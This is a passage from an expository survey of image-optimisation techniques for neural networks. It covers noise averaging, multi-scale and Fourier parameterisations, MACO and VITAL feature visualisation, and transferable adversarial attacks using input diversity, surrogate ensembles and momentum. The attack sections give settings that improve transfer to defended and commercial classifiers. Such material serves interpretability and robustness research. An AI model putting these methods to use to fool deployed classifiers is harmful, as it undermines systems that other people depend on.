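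The search maximised the average logit E[S_c(x + n)], with σ = 0.5 for the noise n. Each of the 300 steps used the mean gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The image could move up to an L2 distance of 40 from the original, a typical change of about 0.1 per pixel value for a 224 by 224 picture. The search produced recognisable features of the target class on the smoothed network, but what looked like a grainy photograph on an ordinary network.

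They also compared 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 and 75 draws per step. Using more than 20 made little difference, and even one draw gave fairly similar images, though they were less developed. A terrier, for instance, had fewer ears. This is what we would expect from the example for a long search with small steps, since one draw per step still gives 300 draws in total.

The choice of score also affected the gradient estimate. Averaging logits over a few draws gives a gradient that is correct on average, but averaging probabilities and then taking the logarithm does not, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Kaur and colleagues got better images from the logits, but this may partly be because logits and probabilities also give different results in searches without noise.

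These experiments don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the ResNet-50 was trained on noisy images. Such training can change the network's gradients even when the search adds no noise. Smilkov and colleagues compared training with noise and averaging over noise on their maps, and judged by eye that each helped and that the combination worked best. So averaging probably contributed to Kaur and colleagues' pictures, but an ordinary network would probably not produce pictures as good with the same 20 draws.

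### Adding noise to improve transfer

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used input noise on networks that had no special training. At each step, they computed the gradient at about 30 noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.05 and kept only the signs. They then moved each pixel value up or down according to the majority sign across the copies.

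The vote can differ in sign from the mean gradient. If the gradients for one pixel value are +10, −1 and −1 across three copies, the mean is positive but the vote is negative. The method therefore doesn't follow the gradient of J exactly. Without the inner signs, it would follow that gradient and, as Huang and colleagues note, reduce to an earlier attack by Wu and Zhu.

The experiments used 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. The search used Inception v3 as the surrogate, and the table shows average success on other networks, calculated from the paper's results. The three defended networks had adversarial examples in their training data. With momentum, each step also follows a running total of earlier gradients.

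| Attack | Three ordinary networks: plain → with noise | Three defended networks: plain → with noise |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 25% → 44% | 8% → 15% |
| Several steps | 18% → 39% | 4% → 20% |
| Several steps with momentum | 37% → 77% | 11% → 36% |

The noisy version needs about 30 times as many gradients per step, but more computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Without noise or momentum, taking several steps instead of one made transfer worse, because the image fit the surrogate more closely.

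The one-step attack also fooled Inception v3 itself more often, with its success rate rising from 67% to 88%. Agreement between models can't explain this improvement, since only one model is involved. More likely, the gradient at the original photograph doesn't reliably show which direction to take for a step as large as 16/255, and the vote gives a direction that stays effective over more of that distance. By contrast, the convolution of Dong and colleagues made their one-step attack slightly worse at fooling its surrogate.

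Adding the convolution, which blurs the gradient, to the noisy attack with momentum raised average success against defended networks from 36% to 61%, while success against ordinary networks stayed at 77%. This suggests that noise and blurring have at least partly different effects.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −0.08 and 0.08 and got the same performance. The two are about equally strong, since this uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.046. Their shapes would matter in one dimension, where uniform noise between −r and r multiplies a ripple by sin(wr)/(wr). For the earlier example, this factor is −0.19, which reverses the ripple. But a ripple in an image usually depends on thousands of pixel values, and the sum of many small independent contributions is close to normal whatever the shape of each one. Both kinds of noise therefore shrink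 the ripple by nearly the same factor. That would explain the result, and it means the strength of the noise deserves more attention than its distribution.

### How much noise to add

By the formula for the ripple, noise with a standard deviation of a third of the ripple's wavelength removes about 90% of the ripple. It removes only 18% of a slower variation whose wavelength is ten standard deviations. The best standard deviation lies between the scale of the fluctuations that trap the search and the scale of the changes the search is meant to follow. Nobody knows either scale in advance for a real network, so researchers try several noise levels and choose among them.

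| Source | Noise (standard deviation) | Draws | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | 10% to 20% of the image's range of values | 50 | None: one averaged gradient |
| Kaur and colleagues | 0.5, also 0.25 and 1.0 | 20 | 300 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.05 | 30 | 12 |

The much higher noise level in the second row suits a network trained on noisy images but would be a poor starting point for any other. In the transfer experiments, success rose steeply with the first small amounts of noise and then levelled off. It also rose quickly up to about 30 draws per step and slowly after that. The attack takes only 12 steps, which leaves little opportunity for errors to average out across steps.

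Speckle in the finished image is the usual sign of too little noise or too few draws. You can tell which by computing the averaged gradient twice at the same image, with separate draws. If the correlation between the two estimates is near 1, sampling error is small and more draws won't help. A correlation of 0.5 means the error is as large as the gradient itself. If speckle remains with more noise and a high correlation, it probably comes from the part of the gradient that is the same in every noisy copy. Pixel noise can't remove that part, but jitter may if the pattern stays fixed to the pixel grid.

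Too much noise makes fine features disappear from the picture, because the search gains little from adding details that the model can't detect. A detail of contrast c covering k pixel values has a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly c√k/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With c = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a detail covering 10 values has a ratio of 0.6, and the noise hides it. A shape covering 1,000 values has a ratio of 6 and remains clear.

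This fits what Kaur and colleagues saw when they changed the noise level. At 0.25, the search scattered features of the target class across the image, while at 1.0 it tended to produce a single object. Stronger noise can therefore improve the overall composition while removing detail. But each noise level used a separately trained network, so the change in the images may come partly from the training.

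Heavy noise also gives an ordinary network inputs unlike anything in its training data. Huang and colleagues warn that strong noise may change the network's prediction, which makes its gradient a poor guide. They add that covering a larger region around the image takes more noise samples. A simple check is to run the model on noisy copies of real photographs. If it no longer recognises them, the noise is too strong for that model.

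*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) deals with this problem by putting a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, so that the pair can classify noisy images. The method is a defence, but a search could use the same pair. The resulting picture would show what the two networks respond to together, which is a drawback for studying the classifier alone.

Adding noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) added noise at 20% of the range to 1,000 photographs and found that about 12.6% of values were out of bounds. It argues that these values leave a residue in the averaged gradient that more noise samples don't remove. Clipping keeps the values within range, but the noise then no longer averages to zero for pixels near black or white, and no gradient passes back through the clipped values.

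The noise level can change during a search. In a one-dimensional example by Kleinberg and colleagues, weak noise left some runs in poor local minima, and strong noise turned the search into a random walk. A moderate level brought every run into the general area of the solution. Restarting from there with less noise brought them closer, because the remaining local minima lay outside the region they had reached. Their example uses update noise, but the same schedule makes sense for input noise. Early steps can use a larger σ, which smooths the objective more, to find the main shapes, and later steps can reduce σ to recover the detail.

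## Building the image from several resolutions

A search can also find the main shapes before the details by treating the coarse and fine parts of the image differently. The terms "multi-scale" and "multi-resolution" cover three practices:

- working from coarse to fine, where the search starts with a small or blurred image and adds detail in stages
- optimising all scales at once, where the image is a sum of components of different sizes and each step changes every component
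- showing the model resized copies, where the image has a single resolution but the model receives a randomly resized version of it.

Only resized copies change the final objective, because the image then has to score well at several sizes.

### Coarse first, fine later

*Feature Visualization* traces both multi-scale search and jitter back to the blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). DeepDream, the program that grew out of that post, runs the search on a shrunken image, enlarges the result and continues at the larger size, working through a series of sizes called octaves.

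*Hypersolid* (2026) builds an image at increasing resolutions, aiming to match its internal vector in the network to that of a given photograph. The search starts at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges the image to 56, 112, 168 and finally 224 pixels on each side. It takes 4,000 steps at each size, 20,000 in all, with random shifts and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

At the smallest size, the image has only 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, so it cannot contain a one-pixel checkerboard at the final resolution. By the time the search can change single pixels, the picture already has a layout. But the search can change every pixel in the last stage, so noise can still build up if that stage runs for long. The penalty in *Hypersolid* helps to prevent this.

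Gradually reducing blur during the search has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that a blur with a shrinking radius, combined with jitter, worked as well as penalising total variation. They explain that the early blur helps the search find images with more global structure, and that reducing it keeps the final image from looking blurry. When they also enlarged the canvas in stages to avoid duplicate objects, they cut the learning rate from 11 to 6 to 1. The smaller steps made new fragments less likely to appear late in the search.

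Blurring the image differs from blurring the gradient. Suppose a blur keeps a fraction b of some pattern, and each step would add an amount a of it. Blurring the whole image after every step gives

x ← b(x + a), which settles at x = ab/(1 − b)

Suppose each step of the search adds a to the strength of a fine pattern, and blurring multiplies that strength by b = 0.1. If we blur the image by the same amount after every step, the pattern's strength after each blur never exceeds about 0.11a, however long the search runs. If we blur only the gradient, the pattern grows more slowly than it would without blur, by 0.1a per step, but it has no such limit and reaches 10a after 100 steps.

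*Feature Visualization* makes the same distinction. Blurring the image amounts to adding a penalty that grows with frequency, so it changes the objective while the blur is applied, whereas blurring the gradient is preconditioning and leaves the objective unchanged.

### Optimising all scales at once

In a multi-resolution parameterisation, the image is

x = Σ_r U_r P_r

where P_r is the component of size r and the matrix U_r enlarges it to full size. Let g be the gradient of the score for the pixels of x. By the chain rule, the gradient for P_r is U_rᵀg, which adds up g over the pixels that each entry of P_r covers. After a step of size η on every component, the image has moved by

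η Σ_r U_r U_rᵀ g = ηMg

The matrix M is the preconditioner. Take four pixels in a row, with components of sizes 1, 2 and 4, and enlarge each component by repeating its values (nearest-neighbour upsampling). The component of size 1 has one value shared by all four pixels, the component of size 2 has one value for each half, and the component of size 4 has one value per pixel. Adding up their contributions gives

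```
    3  2  1  1
M = 2  3  1  1
    1  1  3  2
    1  1  2  3
```

Multiplying some simple patterns by M shows how much faster the coarse ones move:

| Pattern in the gradient | From size 1 | From size 2 | From size 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Half against half: (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neighbour against neighbour: (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

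For example, the gradient (4, 2, 1, 1) combines a mean of 2 with one unit of each of the other two patterns. Multiplying it by M gives (18, 16, 11, 11). The pixels' values rank in the same order, but the step now mostly increases overall brightness.

The differences are larger in two dimensions. For a 4 by 4 image, the same three sizes give factors of 21, 5 and 1. For a 224 by 224 image, a 1 by 1 component alone multiplies the step in the mean by 50,176. A step size that suits fine detail can then make the average colour overshoot. One remedy is to multiply each U_r by a weight w_r, which multiplies its term in M by w_r².

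Building the image from several resolutions doesn't move the maxima. Every image stays reachable because the full-size component can produce any image by itself. M multiplies every pattern by at least 1, so Mg is zero only where g is zero.

With a perturbation budget, an adversarial search that builds the image this way can get stuck at an image that is not a maximum, even though the objective is the same. Suppose the score is 3x₁ − x₂ for the two-pixel image from the first section, where x₁ = a + b₁ and x₂ = a + b₂. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the best change is +ε for x₁ and −ε for x₂, which gains 4ε. But M turns the gradient (3, −1) into (5, 1), so both pixels rise. If the search clips them after each step, both end at +ε and the gain is only 2ε. The convolution of Dong and colleagues can cause the same problem, because it also changes the gradient before the clipping.

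### What Adam changes

The factors of 7, 3 and 1 hold for plain gradient steps, which Fort and Whitaker use with components from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. Adam instead divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so on the first step every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same distance.

In the four-pixel example, the overall mean then gets three units, one from each component. The half-against-half pattern gets two and the finest pattern gets one, so the ratio falls from 7:3:1 to 3:2:1.

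Adam's steps also depend on the signs of the gradients in a way that no fixed matrix can describe. When the gradient over the pixels is (4, 2, 1, 1), every parameter's gradient is positive, so the first step raises all four pixels equally. Later steps depend on how steady each gradient is, and a gradient that keeps changing sign produces little movement. A coarse component's gradient is the sum of many pixels' gradients, so random fluctuations partly cancel, and Adam may favour coarse components for that reason too.

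An earlier technique did something similar without Adam by splitting the gradient into coarse and fine bands (a Laplacian pyramid) and evening out their strengths. Mordvintsev found that this changed visualisations radically, and *Feature Visualization* describes it as a kind of adaptive learning rate.

### Fourier preconditioning

Instead of components of different sizes, *Feature Visualization* uses waves of different frequencies. We can write this as

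x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where z holds one adjustable coefficient per frequency, w scales each coefficient and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image.

The method aims to search over variables that are uncorrelated and equally strong in natural images. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but if that correlation is the same everywhere in the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. The scale w compensates for coarse waves being much stronger than fine ones in photographs. Red, green and blue values are also correlated, so the method measures their correlation in the training images and removes it with a separate change of variables.

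The strength of a wave in photographs falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is its frequency. With w = 1/f, a plain gradient step multiplies each frequency's part of the gradient by w², or 1/f², so a wave 32 times finer than another changes 1,024 times more slowly for the same gradient. With Adam, which *Feature Visualization* used, dividing by the gradient's recent size cancels one factor of w, and the ratio is nearer 32. Under plain gradient steps, components whose sizes double each time give a similar 1/f² pattern in two dimensions, so the two parameterisations are similar.

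Adversarial searches often emphasise high frequencies rather than low ones. *Feature Visualization* finds that the steepest direction under an L-infinity limit contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, while the preconditioned direction contains fewer.

The preconditioned pictures looked much better and developed faster, though differences in settings make a fair comparison hard. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also regularises it, by leading it to different local solutions. The ordinary search kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it may just have been slow. But with all other regularisers turned off, preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

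When the score has a single peak, preconditioning can look like regularisation even though it only speeds up the optimisation. Suppose each step closes 7% of the remaining gap for a coarse pattern and 1% for a fine one. After 50 steps, the coarse pattern is 97% complete and the fine one about 40%, so the picture looks smooth. After 500 steps, both are at least 99% complete, and preconditioning has made no lasting difference.

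In real networks, the score has many peaks, so preconditioning can also change which one the search reaches. One way to test this would be to continue from a finished preconditioned picture with plain gradient steps. If the score climbs while noise fills the picture, the search had stopped early. If little changes, the picture was probably already close to a local maximum.

Fourier preconditioning is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to features in a network that analyses images of neurons. It also penalises large Fourier coefficients and bright pixels. These penalties alter the objective, unlike the change of variables in Fourier preconditioning.

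### Fixing the magnitudes

Preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't stop it. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that preconditioning was not enough for some newer networks. They made Fourier visualisations for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each frequency. The visualisations had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

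MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues, writes each Fourier coefficient as r·e^(iφ), where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and the phase φ determines where its peaks lie. MACO fixes r at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only φ. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

This is more than preconditioning, because it rules out nearly every image. The image cannot be flat grey or blurred, for example, since the fine waves always keep their full strength. The search has to put that fine detail somewhere, so MACO also produces a transparency mask that hides the areas where the gradients were small during the search.

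MACO also averages its objective over random crops and pixel noise. The crops cover about 25% of the image on average, and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each search takes 256 steps.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Fourier preconditioning and with a search over plain pixels. Both alternatives used ten kinds of transformation from Lucid, the software library released with *Feature Visualization*. For each of three networks, they made 500 class visualisations and computed three scores:

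- Plausibility is the distance, in the network's own features, from a visualisation to photographs of the class.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the features of a whole set of visualisations with those of photographs, using a separate network.
- Transferability is the share of visualisations that six other classifiers assign to the intended class.

Lower is better for plausibility and FID. The transferability figures below are averages over the six classifiers, calculated from the reported results, which don't include transferability for the pixel search.

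| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Plausibility: Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Plausibility: pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID: MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID: Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID: pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transferability: MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Transferability: Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

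The gains in FID over Fourier are small, between 2% and 8%. Transferability is stronger evidence, because MACO roughly doubled it on two networks and the search did not use the six classifiers.

But the fixed magnitudes may not be the main reason for MACO's better results. Fel and colleagues also removed parts of MACO one at a time on FlexiViT, though these scores are on a different scale from those in the main comparison. Removing the crops raised the FID from 208 to 299, and removing the noise as well raised it to 325. Without transformations, Fourier preconditioning had a slightly better FID than MACO, at 313, but a slightly worse plausibility score, at 736 to MACO's 707. The large random crops, which change the objective, seem to matter at least as much as the magnitudes. Running the Fourier method with MACO's crops would help to separate the two effects.

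### Whether the pictures help people

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the visualisations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the one that would activate a given unit more strongly. One group saw Fourier visualisations of the unit, two groups saw MACO visualisations, one with the mask and one without, and a control group saw none. The analysis included 174 of the 191 people recruited. Each judged 19 classes on three networks.

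Both MACO groups did better than the Fourier group and the control group, which saw no visualisation. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times the control group's for MACO without the mask, and about twice the control group's for MACO with it. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly from each other, nor did the Fourier group differ significantly from the control group.

All the units in the study were class outputs, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". Someone who recognises a peacock in the visualisation can choose the photograph that shows more of the peacock. The result is therefore evidence that MACO makes classes recognisable, but it is weak evidence about units inside a network, which may not match any familiar object.

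Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, a faithful visualisation may need an unnatural spectrum, which MACO cannot produce.

### After MACO

Some researchers have since used MACO in their own work, and others have tried to replace it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for instance, uses MACO to draw the concepts behind a classifier's decision.

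Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the activations of real reference images, such as photographs of the target class, instead of maximising the activation. They look for an image whose activations have a similar distribution in several layers. To compare two distributions, they sort each channel's activations in both images and penalise the differences between values of the same rank. This discourages the repetition seen in earlier methods, because an image with 20 ostrich heads would produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, to leave out background that merely appears alongside the feature.

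They checked whether the network under study, and separately a CLIP model, recognised the intended class:

| Method | ResNet50: own network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: own network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 44% | 4% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 99.8% | 68% |
| Photographs | – | 69% | – | 65% |

VITAL also had a much lower FID than MACO, but it optimises something close to FID, as Görgün and colleagues partly acknowledge. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images best matched class names and the patches that most activate an inner unit, and they prompted the most accurate free descriptions. The patch test favours VITAL, which uses such patches as its references. The free descriptions are more convincing evidence, since participants had no label or photograph to guide them.

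MACO does far worse here than in the original tests. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 91% of its ResNetV2 pictures, but in the later tests ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the pictures made for it. The networks were different, and the images were 512 pixels in the original tests and 224 in the later ones. MACO may therefore be sensitive to its settings. Each comparison also comes from researchers testing their own method against an older one.

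VITAL's references also make its pictures harder to interpret. If every photograph of a class contains grass, the method may draw grass even if the class output does not depend on it. The relevance weights reduce this problem for inner units but do not rule it out. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects more broadly that hand-designed constraints, including MACO's and VITAL's, may introduce outside bias, and proposes an alternative named EnergyDPS.

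### Showing the model resized copies

The input-diversity attack resizes the image at random before each gradient step. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, use it to improve transfer. With probability p, each step does the following:

1. Resize the image from 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 329.
2. Place it at a random position on a black square 330 pixels wide.
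3. Compute the gradient for this version and pass it back to the original pixels.

Otherwise, the step uses the image as it is. On average, the search therefore maximises

(1 − p) L(x) + p E[L(T(x))]

where L is the loss for the correct label and T is the random resizing and padding. This is a form of expectation over transformation, although Xie and colleagues distinguish their method from that of Athalye and colleagues, partly because they don't average at each step. The padding also shifts the image, so the attack includes a form of jitter.

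Xie and colleagues used p = 0.5 and a budget of 15/255 on 5,000 photographs. The table shows average transfer rates calculated from their results for three ordinary networks and for three whose training data included adversarial examples.

| Surrogate and attack | Ordinary networks: plain → resized | Defended networks: plain → resized |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, without momentum | 12% → 28% | 3% → 5% |
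| Inception v3, with momentum | 33% → 57% | 7% → 12% |
| ResNet-152, without momentum | 18% → 49% | 4% → 10% |
| ResNet-152, with momentum | 45% → 77% | 14% → 28% |

Success on the surrogate hardly changed in these tests. When the images had to fool six networks at once, resizing reduced success on those six by 1 to 9 percentage points in the attack without momentum. Raising p increased transfer further, but it also increasingly reduced success on the surrogates. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but the images made with resizing and padding transferred best.

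Whether resizing helps depends on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) made adversarial images using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one trained on adversarial examples, then tested the images on four other networks. They shrank the image to as little as 90% of its width, whereas Xie and colleagues enlarged it. With resizing at every step, average transfer rose from 44% to 59% for the ordinary surrogate but fell from 76% to 66% for the adversarially trained one.

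They suggest that resizing skews the gradient on both surrogates, but that averaging over sizes also reduces the noise in the ordinary one's gradient. The adversarially trained network has little noise to reduce, so it doesn't benefit. Their measurements support this explanation, but they present it only as a possible mechanism. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, where resizing changed transfer by at most 1.5 points.

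The adversarially trained surrogate remained the better choice even with resizing. But anyone who tests a defence with this surrogate and leaves resizing on will make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Blurred pictures and borrowed scenes

A blurred picture usually means that the search has not run long enough for the fine components to develop, or that something is suppressing them. Running the search for longer can show which. If detail appears, the preconditioner was only delaying it. If the picture stays soft, the cause may be a constant blur or a penalty on fine patterns. If the average colour swings back and forth, the steps for the coarse components are probably too large.

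It can be hard to tell when the method has supplied part of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues produced a convincing milk can on a table by starting from an average of 15 photographs of milk cans. The average contained a blurry brown surface, which the search turned into the table. When the same procedure began from a random start, it produced a milk can without any relevant setting. The table may still reflect something the network has learned, but we cannot tell from this picture alone.

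A feature that appears from very different starting images probably comes from the network. In the same study, one inner unit produced something like a turtle with goggles even when the search began from averages of human faces or cars. Varying the starting image doesn't test the influence of MACO's magnitudes or VITAL's reference images, because they apply throughout the search. Testing that would require changing the magnitudes or references themselves and seeing which parts of the picture remain.

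## Optimising against several models

Random shifts, pixel noise and resized copies all vary the input to a single model. A search can also vary the model by maximising the average score over several models, which also changes the objective. Because the set of models is finite, the search can compute this average exactly, but this requires one gradient per model at every step.

### Why one model's quirks lose weight

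Suppose the perturbation budget leaves room for only one of two patterns. Faint stripes raise the score for "bird" by 9 on model A but don't change it on models B and C, while a beak raises it by 4 on all three. A search on A alone picks the stripes. A search on the average of the three models picks the beak, because the stripes raise the average by 3 and the beak raises it by 4. With ten models, stripes that work only on A would raise the average by 0.9.

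Comparing networks' gradients gives some idea of how much the networks share. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of five classifiers on 100 photographs. The cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They call such gradients orthogonal, but two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, positive or negative, so the networks share something.

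If every gradient has length 1 and any two have a cosine of 0.04, each gradient consists of a shared part of length √0.04, or 0.2, and a private part of length 0.98. If the private parts are also at right angles to each other, averaging K gradients leaves the shared part at 0.2 and shrinks the private part to 0.98/√K. The last two columns give the cosine between the average and the gradient of a single model.

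| Models averaged | Shared part | Private part | Cosine with a model in the search | Cosine with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

As the search uses more models, each step improves the result less on those models and more on a model outside the search. The last column cannot exceed 0.2, however many models the search uses.

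The calculation assumes that the new model shares as much with the others as they do with each other. In the measurements, the three ResNets had cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 with one another but only 0.01 with GoogLeNet, so a search on ResNets alone would keep patterns specific to ResNets.

### The first ensembles

Liu and colleagues introduced the method because a network often misclassified adversarial examples made for another network, but rarely gave them the wrong label the search was aiming for. When the search used only one network, another network gave the intended label to at most 4% of the images.

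They then searched on four of the five networks at once and tested on the fifth. The fifth network now assigned the intended label to 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNet figures overstate transfer to a different kind of network, because the search still included two other ResNets.

The images optimised against several models were also more distorted, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 23 for the single-surrogate images. The extra distortion doesn't explain the gain, because at most 5% of labels carried over even when the single-surrogate search made changes of about 31. Changes this large are easy to see and far exceed the common limit of 8/255.

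When any wrong label counted as a success, the held-out network correctly classified at most 6% of the images optimised against the ensemble. It correctly classified between 5% and 39% of those optimised against a single surrogate, even though those images had been changed more.

### What to average

A classifier computes logits, turns them into probabilities and then into a loss, and the search can average at any of these stages. With weights w_k that add up to 1, the loss for the correct class y is one of:

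- Logits: the usual loss computed from Σ w_k S_k(x), where S_k(x) holds the logits of model k
- Probabilities: −log Σ w_k P_k(y | x)
- Losses: Σ w_k L_k(x, y)

Averaging gradients is the same as averaging losses, unless the search rescales each gradient first. Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities in their objective, but computed a separate Adam update for each network and summed the updates. Because Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, the networks have roughly equal influence.

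The choice determines which models influence the search most. For example, an attack may only need to make two binary classifiers wrong. Model A is already wrong and gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, while model B is still right and gives it 0.99. The search has to lower each model's margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's.

The loss −log P falls at a rate of 1 − P as the margin grows. This rate is 0.9 for model A, where P is 0.1, and 0.01 for model B, where P is 0.99. Averaging the models' probabilities multiplies each rate by that model's P, giving 0.09 for A and 0.0099 for B. Averaging their logits gives both margins the same weight.

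| The search averages | Weight on A's margin compared with B's |
|---|---|
| Logits | 1 to 1 |
| Probabilities | 9 to 1 |
| Losses | 90 to 1 |

A search that averages losses therefore concentrates almost entirely on the model it has already fooled. In a targeted attack, P is the probability of the target class, which the search is meant to raise. The factor 1 − P is then small for models that already give the target label, so averaging losses concentrates the search on the others.

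Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the three options in untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a maximum perturbation of 16/255. They used four ordinary classifiers, searching on three and testing on the fourth. The table shows the success rate on the held-out classifier, averaged over the four choices of which one to hold out.

| Attack | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
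|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Ten steps | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 79% | 75% | 73% |

Averaging logits ranked first in every test on a held-out network. The ranking is consistent with the two-model example, but these experiments don't show that the uneven weights cause it. The example suggests that the ranking could change for targeted attacks.

Equal weights are the usual starting point. For the competition entry that grew out of this work, Dong and colleagues gave seven models equal weight and an eighth a quarter as much, but did not report whether this helped. Weights can also adapt during the search. At the extreme, each step optimises only for the model with the lowest score. This prevents a high average from hiding a complete failure on one model, but it also lets a single unusual model determine the direction of the whole search.

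Sampling one or a few models at each step saves computation. The gradient is still correct on average, as with random shifts, but a step based on one model consists mostly of the part specific to that model. These parts cancel only over many steps. If only one network is available, variants of it can be used instead. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes "ghost networks", variants made by altering structures inside one network.

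### Momentum

Dong and colleagues are best known for the attack itself, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. Each step updates a running total g and then moves every pixel value by the same amount:

g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x ← x + α sign(g)

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same size before it is added to the total. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. Transfer was best with μ near 1. When μ equals 1, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

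Unlike adding models, momentum changes only the path of the search. The same experiments let us compare the two. The single-surrogate figures below are averaged over all 12 pairs of ordinary networks, and the ensembles combine models by averaging their logits.

| Attack | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 24% | 58% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 52% | 79% |

Each remedy alone more than doubles the success rate, and combining them raises it further. With momentum, using three surrogates gave a success rate 18 to 22 percentage points higher than the best single surrogate on every held-out network, so the gain doesn't come only from including one good model.

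Defended networks were harder to fool. The momentum attack, using six surrogates of which two were defended, succeeded on 23% to 40% of images against three held-out networks whose training data included adversarial examples.

Dong and colleagues think momentum helps the search escape poor local maxima, which fool one model but not others. Consistent with this, they found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also offer a simpler explanation. With ten steps and a budget of 16, a pixel value that always moves the same way ends up 16 from where it started, but one that moves up five times and down five times ends up back at the start. Momentum can therefore produce a larger overall change within the same budget, and a larger change may transfer better even if momentum doesn't help the search escape poor maxima.

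They compare the procedure to training. The image takes the place of a network's weights, the surrogate models take the place of training data, and transfer corresponds to performance on new data. This suggests more surrogates should help for the same reason that more training data does.

### From four models to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how transfer grows with the number of surrogates. (They are not the Liu and Chen of the 2016 paper.) They collected 64 image classifiers, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and formed random groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They tested the resulting adversarial images on seven other models, whose architectures, such as Swin and ConvNeXt, were not among the surrogates.

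The targeted attacks had 40 steps and a budget of 8/255 to make the model classify each of 100 photographs as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The search combined random changes to the image's frequencies with the Common Weakness attack, which favours flat maxima and gradients that agree between models.

Success on the held-out models rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

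success = a log T + C

Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points, whether that means adding one model or 32. According to the *Scaling Laws* study, the slope a for a given target class depends only on the architecture of the model under attack, while C also depends on the settings. With few surrogates, success varied widely depending on which ones were randomly selected.

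Using many surrogates also raised success against defended models, by more than 20% on adversarially trained networks and by more than 70% on a defence that removes noise from the input. Images made this way also transferred to commercial models.

The random frequency changes improved the results of the Common Weakness attack with momentum by 6 to 26 percentage points in six comparisons, across three held-out models and two target classes. An attack can therefore benefit from varying the image even when it already varies the model.

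### How far to trust the formula

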